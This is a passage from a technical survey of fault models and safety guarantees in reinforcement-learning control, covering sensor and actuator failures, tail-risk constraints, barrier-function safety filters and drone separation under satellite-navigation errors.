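*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) uses this design for sensors that count waiting cars. Each lane sensor, or group of sensors, has its own two-state chain. In one scenario, the chance of failure is 1% per step and the chance of recovery is 5%. In another, they are 0.1% and 0.5%. In both, the sensors are out about a sixth of the time, but the average failure lasts 20 steps in the first and 200 in the second. In the tests by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, by contrast, longer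 faults also meant more time without a good reading.

Such designs still seem uncommon. *MEMBOT* (2025), which describes a robot controller with a separate memory module, reports that most earlier work either assumed noisy but uninterrupted observations or tested synthetic noise without time-correlated outages.

*AgentComm-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for cooperating agents, uses the same chain for lost messages. Four simulated agents on a grid depend on messages to find their next waypoints. When the link lost 80% of messages independently, the agents reached 10.0% of their waypoints, and sending every message twice raised this to 21.9%. Sending messages twice also helped when losses came in bursts, though one would expect a smaller benefit. With independent losses, both copies disappear 64% of the time. During a burst, the link is in a bad state where it loses 95% of messages, so two copies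 sent together both disappear about 90% of the time.

### Faults that last for a typical time

If the exit probability is constant and outages last 50 steps on average, an outage that has already lasted 200 steps will still last another 50 on average. That is plausible for a loose connector, but not for a sensor that always takes five seconds to restart.

One solution is to draw a duration when the fault begins and count down. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* describes one such model, the hidden semi-Markov-mode process of Hadoux and colleagues. Another solution is to divide the outage into stages. If the sensor has to pass through five stages, with a 10% chance of completing the current one at each step, the average outage is still 50 steps, but the standard deviation is 21 steps, compared with about 50 for a single stage with the same average. Engineers use chains with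 several bad states to represent fading signals in mobile radio, according to *Layered Constructions for Low-Delay Streaming Codes*.

In both cases the simulator must also store either the remaining time or the current stage as part of the mode, which makes the process Markov again.

### Can a one-step fault model express a permanent fault?

Some formal models of faults have no mode at all. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate an upper limit on the probability that a trained controller reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Their fault model is a function $f$ that gives, for each command, a probability distribution over the lists of commands that the system may actually execute. If a command $a$ fails with probability $p$, the system executes the empty list $\epsilon$ with that probability:

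$$f(a)(\epsilon) = p, \qquad f(a)(a) = 1 - p.$$

A "sticky" command is one that the system sometimes executes twice within a single step. In that case $f(a)(aa) = p$.

The function depends only on the current command, so a failure at one step does not affect the chance of failure at the next. If each command fails with probability 10%, the chance that all commands fail over the seven steps that Bacci and Parker analyse is one in ten million. If instead 10% of robots have a dead motor from the start, all seven commands fail in 10% of episodes.

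The model can still express a fault that is certain. Setting $p = 1$ makes the motor permanently dead, and a function that maps every command to the same one describes a stuck actuator. An analyst could therefore account for faults that last the whole episode by running the calculation once for a healthy motor and once for a dead one, then weighting the two results by how common each condition is.

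To represent a fault that begins partway through a run, the state needs a mode that records whether the fault has occurred. Within the existing definition, the analyst can add a "break" command that the policy never chooses, and let every real command $a$ become "break, then $a$" with a small probability. The environment model, which Bacci and Parker treat as a known function, records the break and ignores the motor from then on. The mode would add to the states their analysis has to search, and analysing seven steps already took about 50 minutes for a pendulum and 30 minutes for a pole on a cart.

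Their failed command also differs physically from a real one. An empty list leaves the whole state unchanged, so a falling pendulum would hang in the air for one step, whereas it would keep falling with a dead motor. The experiments avoid this problem because they use only sticky commands, with a probability of 20%.

The policies they analyse have no memory and receive the full state. This is reasonable for their fault model, because past failures contain no information about future ones. With a lasting fault, these policies would be at a disadvantage.

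### Failure through use

*A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators* (Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot whose actuators may break whenever they are used. If the robot gives command $u$ in state $s$, the actuator survives with probability $\rho(s, u)$ and otherwise stops working for good. The robot always has access to the mode, which is the set of actuators that still work.

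Their example is a robot that can drive on either wheels or tracks. The wheels are faster on roads but fail more often. One route to the robot's goal crosses a bridge where tracks aren't allowed because they are too slow. Under a plan that ignores failures, the robot uses its wheels all the way, and if they break just before the bridge, it has to go back and take a long detour through sand. Under the plan that accounts for failures, the robot drives on tracks before the bridge to save its wheels for the crossing. If the wheels had a 2% chance of failing in each grid cell, for instance, driving on them for ten cells before the bridge would mean an 18% chance of arriving without them.

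A policy can learn this kind of caution only if the fault model makes a part's failure depend on how much it is used. If the wheels broke at random times regardless of what the robot did, using them less would not make them last longer.

Baldes and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning already contains a crude fault model. The discount factor $\gamma$ is equivalent to a chance of $1 - \gamma$ at each step that the whole robot fails permanently. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot lasts 100 steps on average. Their model replaces this total failure with the loss of one actuator at a time.

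Tracking which actuators still work makes the decision problem much larger, because $k$ actuators have $2^k$ possible working sets. With 12 actuators on a six-by-six grid, there are 147,456 combinations of position and mode. A standard planner became impractical beyond six actuators. Solving the most damaged cases first made twelve feasible. This order works because a robot with permanent faults never returns to a healthier mode.

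### Failure at the worst moment

Mguni (2019), in *Cutting Your Losses*, replaces the probability of failure with an opponent. The controller chooses actions to maximise its return, while an adversary observes the state and chooses the moment of failure that will hurt the controller most. In the actuator example, the failure leaves the controller with a smaller set of actions for the rest of the episode. If $G(s)$ is the best return it can still get from state $s$ with that smaller set, the value of the game satisfies

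$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Big],\; G(s) \Big\}.$$

The first term is the return the controller can expect if the adversary waits, and the second is the return that remains if the failure happens now. The adversary causes the failure at the first state where waiting would not reduce the controller's return further. Mguni proves that this game has a unique value and that the controller can act optimally using only the current state.

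Suppose a robot can earn 100 points by crossing a narrow bridge or 80 by going around. A motor failure at the worst point would reduce its score to 0 on the bridge or 50 on the detour. Against the adversary, the robot takes the detour, because 50 is better than 0. If the same failure had a probability of 1%, the bridge would average 99 points and the detour 79.7. The detour has the better average only if the probability is above about 29%.

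The adversary chooses when the failure happens but, in this example, not which actuators fail. The model allows one failure and no recovery, so it can't represent an intermittent fault or a second breakdown. The failure is also visible to the controller when it happens, since the controller switches to the best policy for the remaining actions. *Admissable* (2026) uses an adversary for missing observations, and its model includes information sources that disappear permanently.

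### Which parts fail together?

If each component has its own fault mode, a researcher must also decide whether the modes are related. Baldes and colleagues treat breakdowns as independent events, but one can still lead to another. When the wheels fail, the robot has to use its tracks more, so they are more likely to break.

A transition matrix can also express direct dependence. In *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures*, de Maddalena, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) plan routes for a robot with eight thrusters that glides over a flat floor to simulate a spacecraft. Each thruster either works or has permanently failed, which gives 256 combinations. The researchers reduce these to four modes: all thrusters work, the sideways group is lost, the forward group is lost, or all thrusters are lost. If a single sideways thruster fails, they count its whole group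 as lost, which is pessimistic but keeps the problem small.

Each row of their matrix, shown here in percentages, lists the probabilities of the next mode, given the current one:

| Current mode | Next: all work | Next: sideways lost | Next: forward lost | Next: everything lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All work | 99% | 0.495% | 0.495% | 0.01% |
| Sideways lost | 0% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Forward lost | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
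| Everything lost | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A step here is the journey from one waypoint to the next. The zeros below the diagonal mean that nothing is ever repaired, and the last row makes total loss permanent.

The matrix also makes failures in the two groups partly dependent. The chance of losing both in one step is four times the roughly 0.000025 expected if they failed independently. Once one group is lost, the other fails at about twice its previous rate. The researchers assumed these numbers for a demonstration and did not estimate them from thruster data.

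The probability of arrival comes from multiplying the matrix along a route and removing, at each waypoint, the modes that can't reach the next one. For the best route it is 95.1%, made up of a 90.4% chance that nothing fails and a 4.7% chance that the robot arrives despite a failure. The robot can still arrive because it gets clear of an obstacle early and then moves straight towards the goal, so it will drift there even if every thruster fails. In the laboratory, the robot completed such routes after the researchers disabled thrusters. These were single runs, with the failure timed to occur after the robot had cleared the obstacle, so they show that the manoeuvre works but can't confirm the 95.1%.

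The matrix leaves out a dependence between the real robot's thrusters. Losing one group made the other about 40% stronger because of how the robot regulates air pressure.

In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) represent the mode as a list $h$ of each joint's strength, from 0 for disabled to 1 for healthy. The robot executes $h$ times the command. On a simulated walker with six joints, they tested all 1,545 combinations of up to three weak joints at strengths of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.

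This covers the possibilities thoroughly but makes an unusual assumption about how often each occurs. Of the 1,545 conditions, 1,280 have three weak joints. If each joint failed independently with a probability of 1%, only about two robots in 100,000 would have that many. An average over the conditions therefore mostly measures performance with three weak joints. A designer may want that if one cause, such as a weak battery, can affect many joints at once. But the joints would then probably weaken by similar amounts, as in the researchers' tests on a robot arm, where all the weak joints have the same strength.

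The same value of $h$ also represents different faults on different robots. When $h = 0$, a joint of the walker goes limp because the walker's policy commands torques. The policies for the four-legged Go2 and the two-legged Cassie command positions, so a joint with $h = 0$ holds a standard pose instead.

### What does the policy know about the fault?

The planners of Baldes and of de Maddalena, and the controller in Mguni's game, can respond to a failure as soon as it happens. This is realistic if a motor reports its own breakdown or obviously stops moving, but less so if it has lost 30% of its torque.

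A policy that doesn't receive the mode can keep a *belief*, which is a probability $b_t(m)$ for each possible mode. Suppose that the policy receives the full state $s_t$ and that the fault affects only the motion. After each step, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{t+1}(m') \propto \sum_m q(m' \mid m, s_t, a_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, m)\; b_t(m),$$

where $\propto$ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Modes that predicted the observed motion well gain probability. If the mode is fresh at every step, the belief always returns to $\mu$.

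A policy can detect a weak motor sooner if it commands more torque. Suppose that 1% of motors deliver half of what the policy commands, and the rest deliver all of it. Each movement also includes random noise with a standard deviation of half the movement a healthy motor makes at full torque. If the motor is weak and the policy commands full torque, "weak" becomes the more likely explanation after about nine steps on average. With commands at a tenth of full torque, it takes about 900. A robot that moves gently may therefore have a weak motor for a long time without usable evidence of it, and then need full torque in an emergency.

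Zhang and colleagues train a second neural network to estimate $h$ from the last ten steps of observations and commands, rather than calculating a belief. The true values from the simulator serve as the training targets. In operation, the policy receives only the estimate. In their main tests, the faults stay the same throughout each episode. They leave changing faults, locked joints, and combined sensor and actuator faults to future work.

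The rule $q$ also determines how much history is worth keeping. If a motor switches between weak and healthy at the same rates as the lasting sensor outages, the correlation between its condition now and its condition 200 steps ago is only about 1%, so evidence that old is almost no help in judging its current condition. If the fault is permanent, old evidence stays useful, and a network that keeps only the last ten steps discards most of what the robot could have learned about its damage.

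## What becomes of safety guarantees after a component fails?

A mathematical safety guarantee can fail in a faulty system for two reasons. It may limit only the average over many episodes, which still allows a few terrible ones. Or it may depend on a model of a healthy machine, and that model becomes inaccurate when a component breaks.

### A budget that averages over the faults

Suppose that a robot incurs a cost of 1 at every unsafe step, and that its budget is 25 per 1,000-step episode. In healthy episodes its cost is 5. In 2% of episodes it has a fault, and its cost is 200. The mean is

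$$0.98 \times 5 + 0.02 \times 200 = 8.9,$$

which is well under the budget, although every faulty episode exceeds it eightfold. Even a robot that was unsafe at all 1,000 steps of every faulty episode would have a mean cost of 24.9 and would satisfy the constraint.

The learner hasn't made a mistake here, because a constrained Markov decision process limits only the expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this doesn't guarantee that every episode stays within budget. Under the paper's safety theorem, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, every policy the learner tries meets the budget *on average*. A reader could easily mistake this for a high probability that each episode is safe.

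Discounting can hide a fault even further. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) defines the budget in a common way, discounting future costs as well as future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, 200 unsafe steps at the start of an episode add 87 to the discounted cost. If the fault begins at step 500, 200 unsafe steps from that point add only 0.6.

High costs can concentrate in a few episodes even when nothing is broken. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested five standard algorithms on three simulated tasks in which a robot navigates among hazards. Each trained policy ran for 100 episodes with a cost budget of 25. The worst tenth of episodes averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also had a mean cost above the budget, so an ordinary evaluation would have caught them. But on one task, constrained policy optimisation had a mean cost of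 only 19, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Every episode had a new layout, so some were probably much harder than others. A fault would add another source of bad episodes.

### Stricter constraints and their price

One remedy is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, known as the *conditional value at risk*. If $\alpha$ is 10%, it is the mean cost of the worst tenth. For the robot in the example, both measures depend on how common the fault is:

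| Episodes with the fault | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| 1% | 7.0 | 24.5 |
| 2% | 8.9 | 44 |
| 10% | 24.5 | 200 |

A budget of 25 on the mean cost permits this fault in about 10% of episodes. The same budget on the mean cost of the worst tenth permits it in only 1%, because healthy episodes then make up most of that tenth and lower its average cost. An engineer therefore has to choose $\alpha$, the fraction of worst episodes averaged, with the rarest important fault in mind. But a smaller $\alpha$ makes the measure harder to estimate. If 2% of episodes are faulty, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no faulty episodes.

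In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, the amount of reward lost to a tail limit varied greatly between tasks. On a navigation task with many hazards, they tightened four kinds of constraint and the reward fell towards zero, yet the cost in the worst tenth stayed above about 130. On simulated runners with a speed limit, several methods met the tail limit and kept a high reward. One HalfCheetah policy scored about 2,900 with a cost of zero.

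They suggest that a tail limit is achievable when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. By the same reasoning, a robot that can still do its job safely with a weak motor should be able to meet the limit. If the fault makes the job dangerous, the robot may be able to meet the limit only by stopping work. These last two points are extrapolations, since their robots had no faults.

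Hou and colleagues use a substitute for a tail limit that needs less computation. They train five networks to predict future cost and penalise actions on which the predictions disagree. In 175 training runs across five tasks, no competing method had both a higher mean reward and a lower tail cost on any task. However, the algorithm multiplies this penalty by the weight it currently gives to the mean cost. When the mean cost stays below the budget, that weight falls to zero and the penalty disappears. For a robot with a mean cost of 8.9 and a budget of 25, the method would therefore do nothing about the faulty episodes.

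A *chance constraint* instead limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state:

$$P(\text{every state in the episode is safe}) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds under which limiting the probability of an unsafe episode to $\delta$ gives a better trade-off between performance and safety than constraining cumulative cost. But if $\delta$ is 2% and the fault occurs in 2% of episodes, a policy that is safe in all other episodes can meet this limit and still be unsafe every time the fault occurs.

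A small enough cumulative budget can also enforce a chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a cost function that, without discounting, permits an average of at most $\delta$ unsafe steps per episode. Each unsafe episode contains at least one unsafe step, so at most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes can be unsafe.

The conversion is very strict when faults last. If $\delta$ is 0.02 and each unsafe episode contains 200 unsafe steps, the converted constraint permits only one unsafe episode in 10,000, while the chance constraint would permit one in 50. The two limits would be nearly the same if violations were independent and lasted one step each.

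The most direct remedy is a separate budget for each fault mode $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t \,\Big|\, m\Big] \le d \quad \text{for every } m.$$

The robot fails this test because its mean cost with the fault is 200, and it would fail no matter how rare the fault was. Applying the constraint requires a list of the faults but not their probabilities, which engineers often don't know.

Requiring safety constraints to hold in every fault mode is a special case of a robust constrained decision process. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines this as a process in which every constraint must hold under the worst model in a given set. Here the set contains one model for each fault mode. The standard definition also maximises the worst-case reward, but a designer who cares mainly about healthy operation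 could maximise the average reward instead and make only the safety constraints robust.

Robust constrained MDPs are harder to solve than ordinary ones. The usual method adds the cost to the objective with a weight, then adjusts the weight until the policy meets the cost limit. Ganguly (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, explains that this method isn't valid for robust problems, because the weighted problem and the original may have different optimal values. The worst model for the reward may also differ from the worst model for the cost. Ganguly's algorithm therefore reduces the cost whenever a constraint is violated and improves the reward only when all constraints hold.

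A budget for each mode may also be impossible to meet. If a car's brakes fail completely at high speed, no driving policy can stop it in time, so the designer would have to set a looser budget for that mode or limit the car's speed in every mode.

### A safety filter with the wrong brakes

A *safety filter* checks each command and replaces it if it would lead to an unsafe state. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number $B(s)$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative outside. The filter accepts a command only if its model predicts

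$$B(s_{t+1}) \ge \kappa\, B(s_t),$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the safety margin can shrink by at most 20% per step, so the vehicle slows down well before the boundary. With $\kappa = 0$, the filter intervenes only when the next step would cross the boundary. If the policy's command fails the test, the filter picks the nearest one that passes. A system that starts in a safe state then stays safe whatever the policy commands, provided that the model is correct and some command always passes.

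For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, a natural choice of $B$ is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. If the vehicle is $D$ metres away, travels at speed $v$ and can brake at $b$,

$$B = D - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 10 m/s with 5 m/s² of braking, the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop. With 12 metres available, it has 2 metres to spare, so a filter with $\kappa = 0$ allows full speed.

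Now suppose the brakes have lost half their power, so the vehicle needs 20 metres to stop. Even if it brakes as hard as it can from 12 metres, it hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{100 - 2 \times 2.5 \times 12}$, or 6.3 m/s. If it continues at full speed until the filter intervenes at 10 metres, it hits at 7.1 m/s.

The filter keeps measuring distance and speed during the stop, but this feedback doesn't help. In its model, full braking keeps $B$ constant, but $B$ actually falls by half a metre for every metre travelled and becomes negative after 4 metres. By then the filter is already commanding full braking and has no stronger command available.

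Independent errors of the same size are much less dangerous. Suppose the braking force is correct on average but has a random error of 50%, redrawn every 0.1 seconds. A normal stop takes 2 seconds, so it includes 20 separate errors, which mostly cancel. After 2 seconds, the vehicle's position is typically off by about 1.3 metres. With half-power brakes and no obstacle in the way, it would have gone 5 metres too far and still be moving at 5 m/s. The random errors use up the 2-metre margin and cause a collision in fewer than one stop in ten, whereas the lasting fault causes a collision in every stop.

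### Why detecting the fault may come too late

Losing braking power shrinks the set of states from which a policy can keep the vehicle safe. The vehicle needs a distance $D \ge v^2/(2b)$ to stop, so halving $b$ doubles the distance it needs at every speed. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, the vehicle is in the safe set for healthy brakes but not the one for weak brakes. If the brakes weaken at that moment, a collision is unavoidable, even if a diagnostic system reports the fault instantly.

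To be safe whether or not the brakes are weak, the vehicle must always stay inside the smaller set. At 12 metres, this would lower its speed limit by 23%, to 7.7 m/s. If only 2% of vehicles have weak brakes, the other 98% slow down unnecessarily. A brake test at the start of each journey would largely avoid this, because only the vehicles that failed it would have to slow down. Setting a separate budget for each fault mode therefore reduces performance much less if the policy can detect which mode it is in.

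Without such a test, the weak brakes can't be detected before the vehicle brakes, because loss of effectiveness causes no error until then. Similarly, the drone with the weak battery hovers normally but needs about 13 metres instead of 5 to stop a descent of 10 m/s.

Many safety filters choose each command by solving a small optimisation problem. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note that this problem may have no solution when the safety constraints conflict with the actuators' limits. For linear systems, they calculate in advance the region where a solution exists, and they illustrate the method on an aircraft. A fault that reduces an actuator's range changes the limits used in that calculation, so an engineer would have to repeat the calculation for each such fault.

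A filter can also make the system less tolerant of faults while it is active. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) analyses a filter that limits the rate at which an aircraft pitches. While the filter was inactive, the system kept its normal gain and phase margins, which measure how much the strength and timing of its response can change before it becomes unstable. When the filter was active, both margins disappeared. A weak actuator changes the strength of the response, so it could cause instability while the filter is protecting the aircraft. The analysis covers only a few representative states, but it is a good reason to test faults while the filter is active as well as in normal flight.

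### A filter that protects the wrong state

Suppose the vehicle's brakes work but its distance sensor reads 3 metres too high. The filter starts braking when the sensor reads 10 metres, but the true distance is then 7 metres, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 5.5 m/s. The filter's calculation is correct for the measured position, from which the vehicle would stop exactly at the obstacle, but the vehicle is actually 3 metres closer.

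*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes in general terms how an error in the estimated state affects a safety guarantee. The error changes the command, so it acts like an actuator error. If the barrier function includes some margin, the original safe set stays protected under small errors. Under larger errors, the guarantee covers only an inflated set, where $B$ may be somewhat negative. For the vehicle, this would guarantee only that it stops no more than 3 metres past the front of the obstacle.

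If the engineer knows that the error never exceeds 3 metres, the filter can subtract 3 metres from every reading. This works for a constant bias, a slow drift and an error that changes at every step, because it depends only on the error's maximum size. The vehicle then stops 3 metres early when the sensor is accurate, and 6 metres early when it reads 3 metres too low.

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) lists some barrier functions that handle bounded errors and others that handle errors with a known probability distribution. Errors from a sensor that an attacker controls may fit neither description, and most methods for that case try to reconstruct the true state from the remaining sensors.

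*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) also uses the remaining sensors. It sets up one safety constraint for each pattern of sensor faults, leaving out the sensors assumed to be faulty in that pattern. A command that satisfies all the constraints is safe whichever pattern is real. But such a command may not exist, because the faults can bias the state estimates so much that the constraints conflict. For example, if one sensor places an obstacle just ahead of a vehicle and another places it just behind, braking and accelerating could each violate one constraint.

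### Small drones with false satellite positions

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested two ways of protecting a trained policy from this kind of error. In their simulator, about 65 delivery drones per episode fly along fixed routes that cross and merge. Once a second, each drone's policy chooses whether to slow down, hold its speed or speed up, in steps of 2.6 m/s. A near mid-air collision occurs whenever two drones come within 100 metres. Zongo and Wei trained the policy with accurate positions, and it had almost no near mid-air collisions under those conditions.

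The positions come from satellite navigation, which can be tens of metres off when signals bounce off buildings, and an attacker can falsify them deliberately. Zongo and Wei model the observation $o$ as a mixture of the true state $s$ and a false one $\xi$:

$$o = (1-R)\,s + R\,\xi.$$

The false state can differ from the true one by up to 60 metres in each horizontal coordinate and 2 m/s in speed, but the headings stay correct. $R$ sets the severity, from 0 for perfect navigation to 1 for the full error.

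Within these limits, an adversary chooses the error that best conceals danger, usually by making the drones seem further apart than they are. At $R = 1$, two drones 100 metres apart could appear to be 220 metres apart. The error is not zero-mean noise, so averaging does not remove it. It also depends on where the other drones are, which makes it structured as well as lasting. An earlier training method by some of the same researchers instead showed the policy either the true state or a false one, chosen at random.

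A real constant offset could be less harmful than this. If bad satellite data shifted every drone's position by the same 60 metres, the distances between them would still be correct.

Both protective methods start from the most dangerous state that is consistent with the observation. The designer chooses an assumed severity $R_{\max}$, and the software moves each pair of drones towards each other by up to that amount. At $R_{\max} = 0.7$, each drone moves by 42 metres per coordinate. The barrier function combines the distance between the drones with how fast they are approaching:

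$$B = \|r\|^2 - 100^2 + \alpha\, r \cdot v,$$

where $r$ is the relative position in metres, $v$ is the relative velocity, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of the approach speed.

The *action filter* calculates how each of the three commands would change $B$ in that worst-case state. It requires $B$ to retain at least 80% of its value after one second, and replaces the policy's command if necessary. The *observation filter* gives the policy the worst-case state instead of the measured one and does not change the policy's command.

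The action filter made almost no difference. It seldom changed a command with $R_{\max}$ up to 0.7, and when $R_{\max} = 1$ and there was little real error, it overrode nearly every command without making the drones safer. Infeasibility doesn't explain this result, because a command that passed the test was almost always available.

The observation filter worked much better. The table gives near-collisions per episode for $R_{\max} = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 5$ seconds, with 100 episodes per setting:

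| Severity $R$ | No filter | Observation filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all the severities tested, the near-collision rate fell from 0.24 to 0.02, and the average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres. But with perfect navigation, the filter seems to have raised the near-collision rate from 0.02 to 0.08. That is about eight near-collisions instead of two, so the increase could be chance, but a false picture of the traffic could plausibly cause it.

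The result depended on the assumed severity, $R_{\max}$. With $R_{\max} = 0.1$, near-collisions stayed frequent once the real severity reached 0.25. With $R_{\max} = 1$, false alarms made near-collisions more frequent when navigation was good. An operator therefore needs a decent estimate of the largest likely error, but it doesn't have to be perfect. The filter with $R_{\max} = 0.7$ still prevented 89% of near-collisions at the full error.

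Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the action filter considers only the next second, so overriding single commands can disrupt the manoeuvres the policy has learned, which take many seconds. As evidence, they report that raising $\alpha$, which gives more weight to approach speed, made the action filter intervene in encounters that the policy would have resolved anyway. At $\alpha = 20$ seconds, it did worse than no filter. The observation filter performed about equally well at every value. The action filter's prediction also assumes that the other drone keeps its speed, although that drone makes its own decisions.

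Still, only the action filter has a formal guarantee, and Zongo and Wei acknowledge that a regulator might prefer it for that reason. The observation filter has none because its safety depends on how a neural network responds to the corrected observation. In this simulation, however, the observation filter gave a lot of protection, while the action filter gave almost none. The comparison may understate what barrier functions can do in general, since the researchers designed this one by hand and added it to a finished policy that could choose only three commands.

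The researchers also did not measure some risks. A drone that sees the others as closer than they are slows down more often, which could delay deliveries. An attacker who could also falsify headings might make a head-on approach look like a harmless crossing.

### Which methods would cover a lasting fault?

Some recent methods assume errors that average zero. Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares (2025), in *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems*, design a safe controller for a linear system with zero-mean Gaussian noise of fixed variance. To keep the probability of violating a constraint below $\epsilon$, they use a safety margin of

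$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}$$

standard deviations, or 4.4 for $\epsilon = 5\%$. For Gaussian noise, 1.6 would be enough. The larger margin works for any distribution with the same mean and variance, so this part of the method doesn't need the bell curve at all. It does need the zero mean. The spare margin could absorb a small steady push, but the guarantee makes no allowance for one. Their method also learns the system's response from recorded data, and data from a healthy actuator would give the wrong response for a weak one.

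Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make a weaker assumption. Their limit on the probability of leaving the safe set requires the barrier condition to hold on average at each step, given everything that has happened so far, and the remaining randomness to have limited variance. The theorem therefore allows errors that are correlated over time or even have a nonzero mean, including those from a lasting fault, as long as the controller still meets the condition.

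A permanent fault is an obstacle to the algorithm because its neural networks predict the next state only from the current state and command, so they would make the same prediction for healthy and weak brakes. The algorithm periodically retrains its networks on new data, so a permanent fault would eventually affect the predictions, though perhaps not before the first emergency stop.

Methods that assume a *bounded* error, like the filter that subtracts 3 metres from every reading, cover a constant bias within the bound. Strictly speaking, their proofs don't cover Gaussian noise, the standard noise test, because a Gaussian error has no largest possible value. This matters little in practice, since an engineer can set the bound at five or six standard deviations and accept a very small risk that an error exceeds it.

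Always preparing for the largest possible error makes a controller very cautious. Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, reduce this caution by estimating the error in flight. They combine a conventional controller, a learned correction and a safety filter for a small aircraft, and assume that both the error and its rate of change are bounded. An estimator called a disturbance observer compares the aircraft's actual motion with the model's prediction. The error of its estimate shrinks exponentially until it is at most

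$$\frac{\text{largest rate of change}}{\text{observer gain}}.$$

This works well for constant and slowly growing faults, because the observer estimates slower changes more accurately. An abrupt fault briefly violates the assumption of slow change, so the filter needs an extra margin until the estimate catches up. Loss of effectiveness is also hard to estimate, because the resulting error changes as quickly as the command. On the vehicle with weak brakes, an observer would have nothing to measure until the vehicle braked. It might then identify the fault within a fraction of a second, but the vehicle would need 20 metres to stop and have only 12.

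Raguse and colleagues also had to keep the learned correction from treating the filter's interventions as a fault, because both make the aircraft depart from the motion the controller intended. They solved this by including the filter's changes in the motion that the correction is meant to match. In a simulation without this step, the learned corrections grew until they reached their preset limits. With it, the aircraft followed safe commands and stayed within its bank and pitch limits when commands were unsafe. The evidence comes from a single simulated flight scenario with errors in the aerodynamic model, so it doesn't show how the method would handle a jammed rudder or a biased gyroscope.

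In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) use the model that most closely matches a lasting actuator fault. It multiplies each command by an unknown constant, exactly like the factor $s$ in the equation for loss of effectiveness. They prove that, under conditions on its starting state and on the possible errors, their controller stays safe even while it is still adapting, without becoming permanently overcautious. The controller needs accurate measurements of the full state, so the proof doesn't cover a biased sensor.

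Their problem statement also sets no limit on the size of the command. With half-power brakes, such a controller could command twice as much braking. That is reasonable for a vehicle that normally brakes gently and has power in reserve. But an emergency stop would take the full power of even healthy brakes, so doubling the command could not make up for the lost braking.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) identifies the feasibility of safety filters as an open problem and partial observability as one of the main obstacles to wider use of these methods. A component fault can cause both difficulties at once, by reducing what the actuators can do and by adding a hidden variable that the controller has to estimate.

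## Can training against a worst-case adversary stand in for a fault model?

A safety filter that subtracts 3 metres from every distance reading works for any error of up to 3 metres, whatever the cause and however long it lasts. Adversarial training applies the same reasoning to the policy. The designer chooses a set of permitted disturbances, and an *adversary*, usually a second learning program, searches that set for whatever hurts the policy most. The policy learns to withstand what the adversary finds. If $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under disturbance $f$, and

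$$\min_{f \in F} J(\pi, f) \ge c,$$

then the return is at least $c$ under every fault in the set $F$. The designer doesn't have to specify failure rates, onset times or durations. The logic is sound, but it helps only if real faults lie inside $F$ and the adversary actually finds the minimum.

### Small errors in every reading

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) placed an adversary between the sensors and the policy. The true state remains $s$, but the policy receives a false state $\hat{s}$ in which each reading may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. They first scaled the readings, which normally gives each a standard deviation of about 1, and then set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 for a simulated two-legged walker and 0.075 for a one-legged hopper and a humanoid.

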